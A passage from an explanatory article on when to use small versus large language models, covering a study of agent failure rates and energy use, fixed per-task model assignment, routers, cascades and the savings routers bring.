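| Tasks that ended in a valid answer | 99.7% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| Tokens per task | 2,356 | 8,040 | 14,618 |
| Seconds per task | 12 | 23 | 23 |

Tools improved the answers, most clearly in question answering, summarisation and credit scoring. But one task in five ended with no usable answer, often because the agent's notes grew too long for the model to take in. Teams of agents failed even more often, typically when one agent handed over to another, and brought almost no improvement. On simple labelling, such as finding company names or judging the tone of a text, many of the models did best alone. Wang and Brorsson recommend falling back to the plain model when an agent gets stuck.

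By the study's figures, agents use less energy per token, but an agent with tools reads and writes more than three times as many tokens, so each task takes nearly twice the energy. The study tested no large model, so it can't show whether a small model with a calculator can replace one. It does show that a small model inside an agent needs a limit on steps and a way to catch the tasks it abandons.

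### When a fixed choice is good enough

Assigning a fixed model to each task type requires types that a program can recognise without interpreting the request. Most companies already have such types because their requests arrive from different places, such as a help-desk form, a code editor or a nightly batch of product pages. The types have to be narrower than "summarisation" or "coding". Length and language were enough to divide the support calls, and for code the useful division is between a function that someone can test and a change to a large program.

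If the small model's failures within a task type fall into a group that a program can recognise, such as calls with three speakers, that group becomes another row in the table. If the failures are scattered, a router that reads the same requests will probably miss them too. The company should then either use a cascade, which checks the small model's answers, or pay for the large model on that type.

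A router is more useful when all requests arrive unlabelled through one chat window. Before paying for one, a company should test it on its own requests against the small model alone, the large model alone and a random assignment that sends the same share of requests to each model. In that comparison, LiteLLM's complexity router did worse than its own small model and was not statistically significantly better than random assignment.

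How much a router saves also depends on the size of the bill. Summarising 100,000 short reports with Fable 5.2 costs $4,800. The best routers save about a third, which here would be $1,600, or the cost of two days of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.
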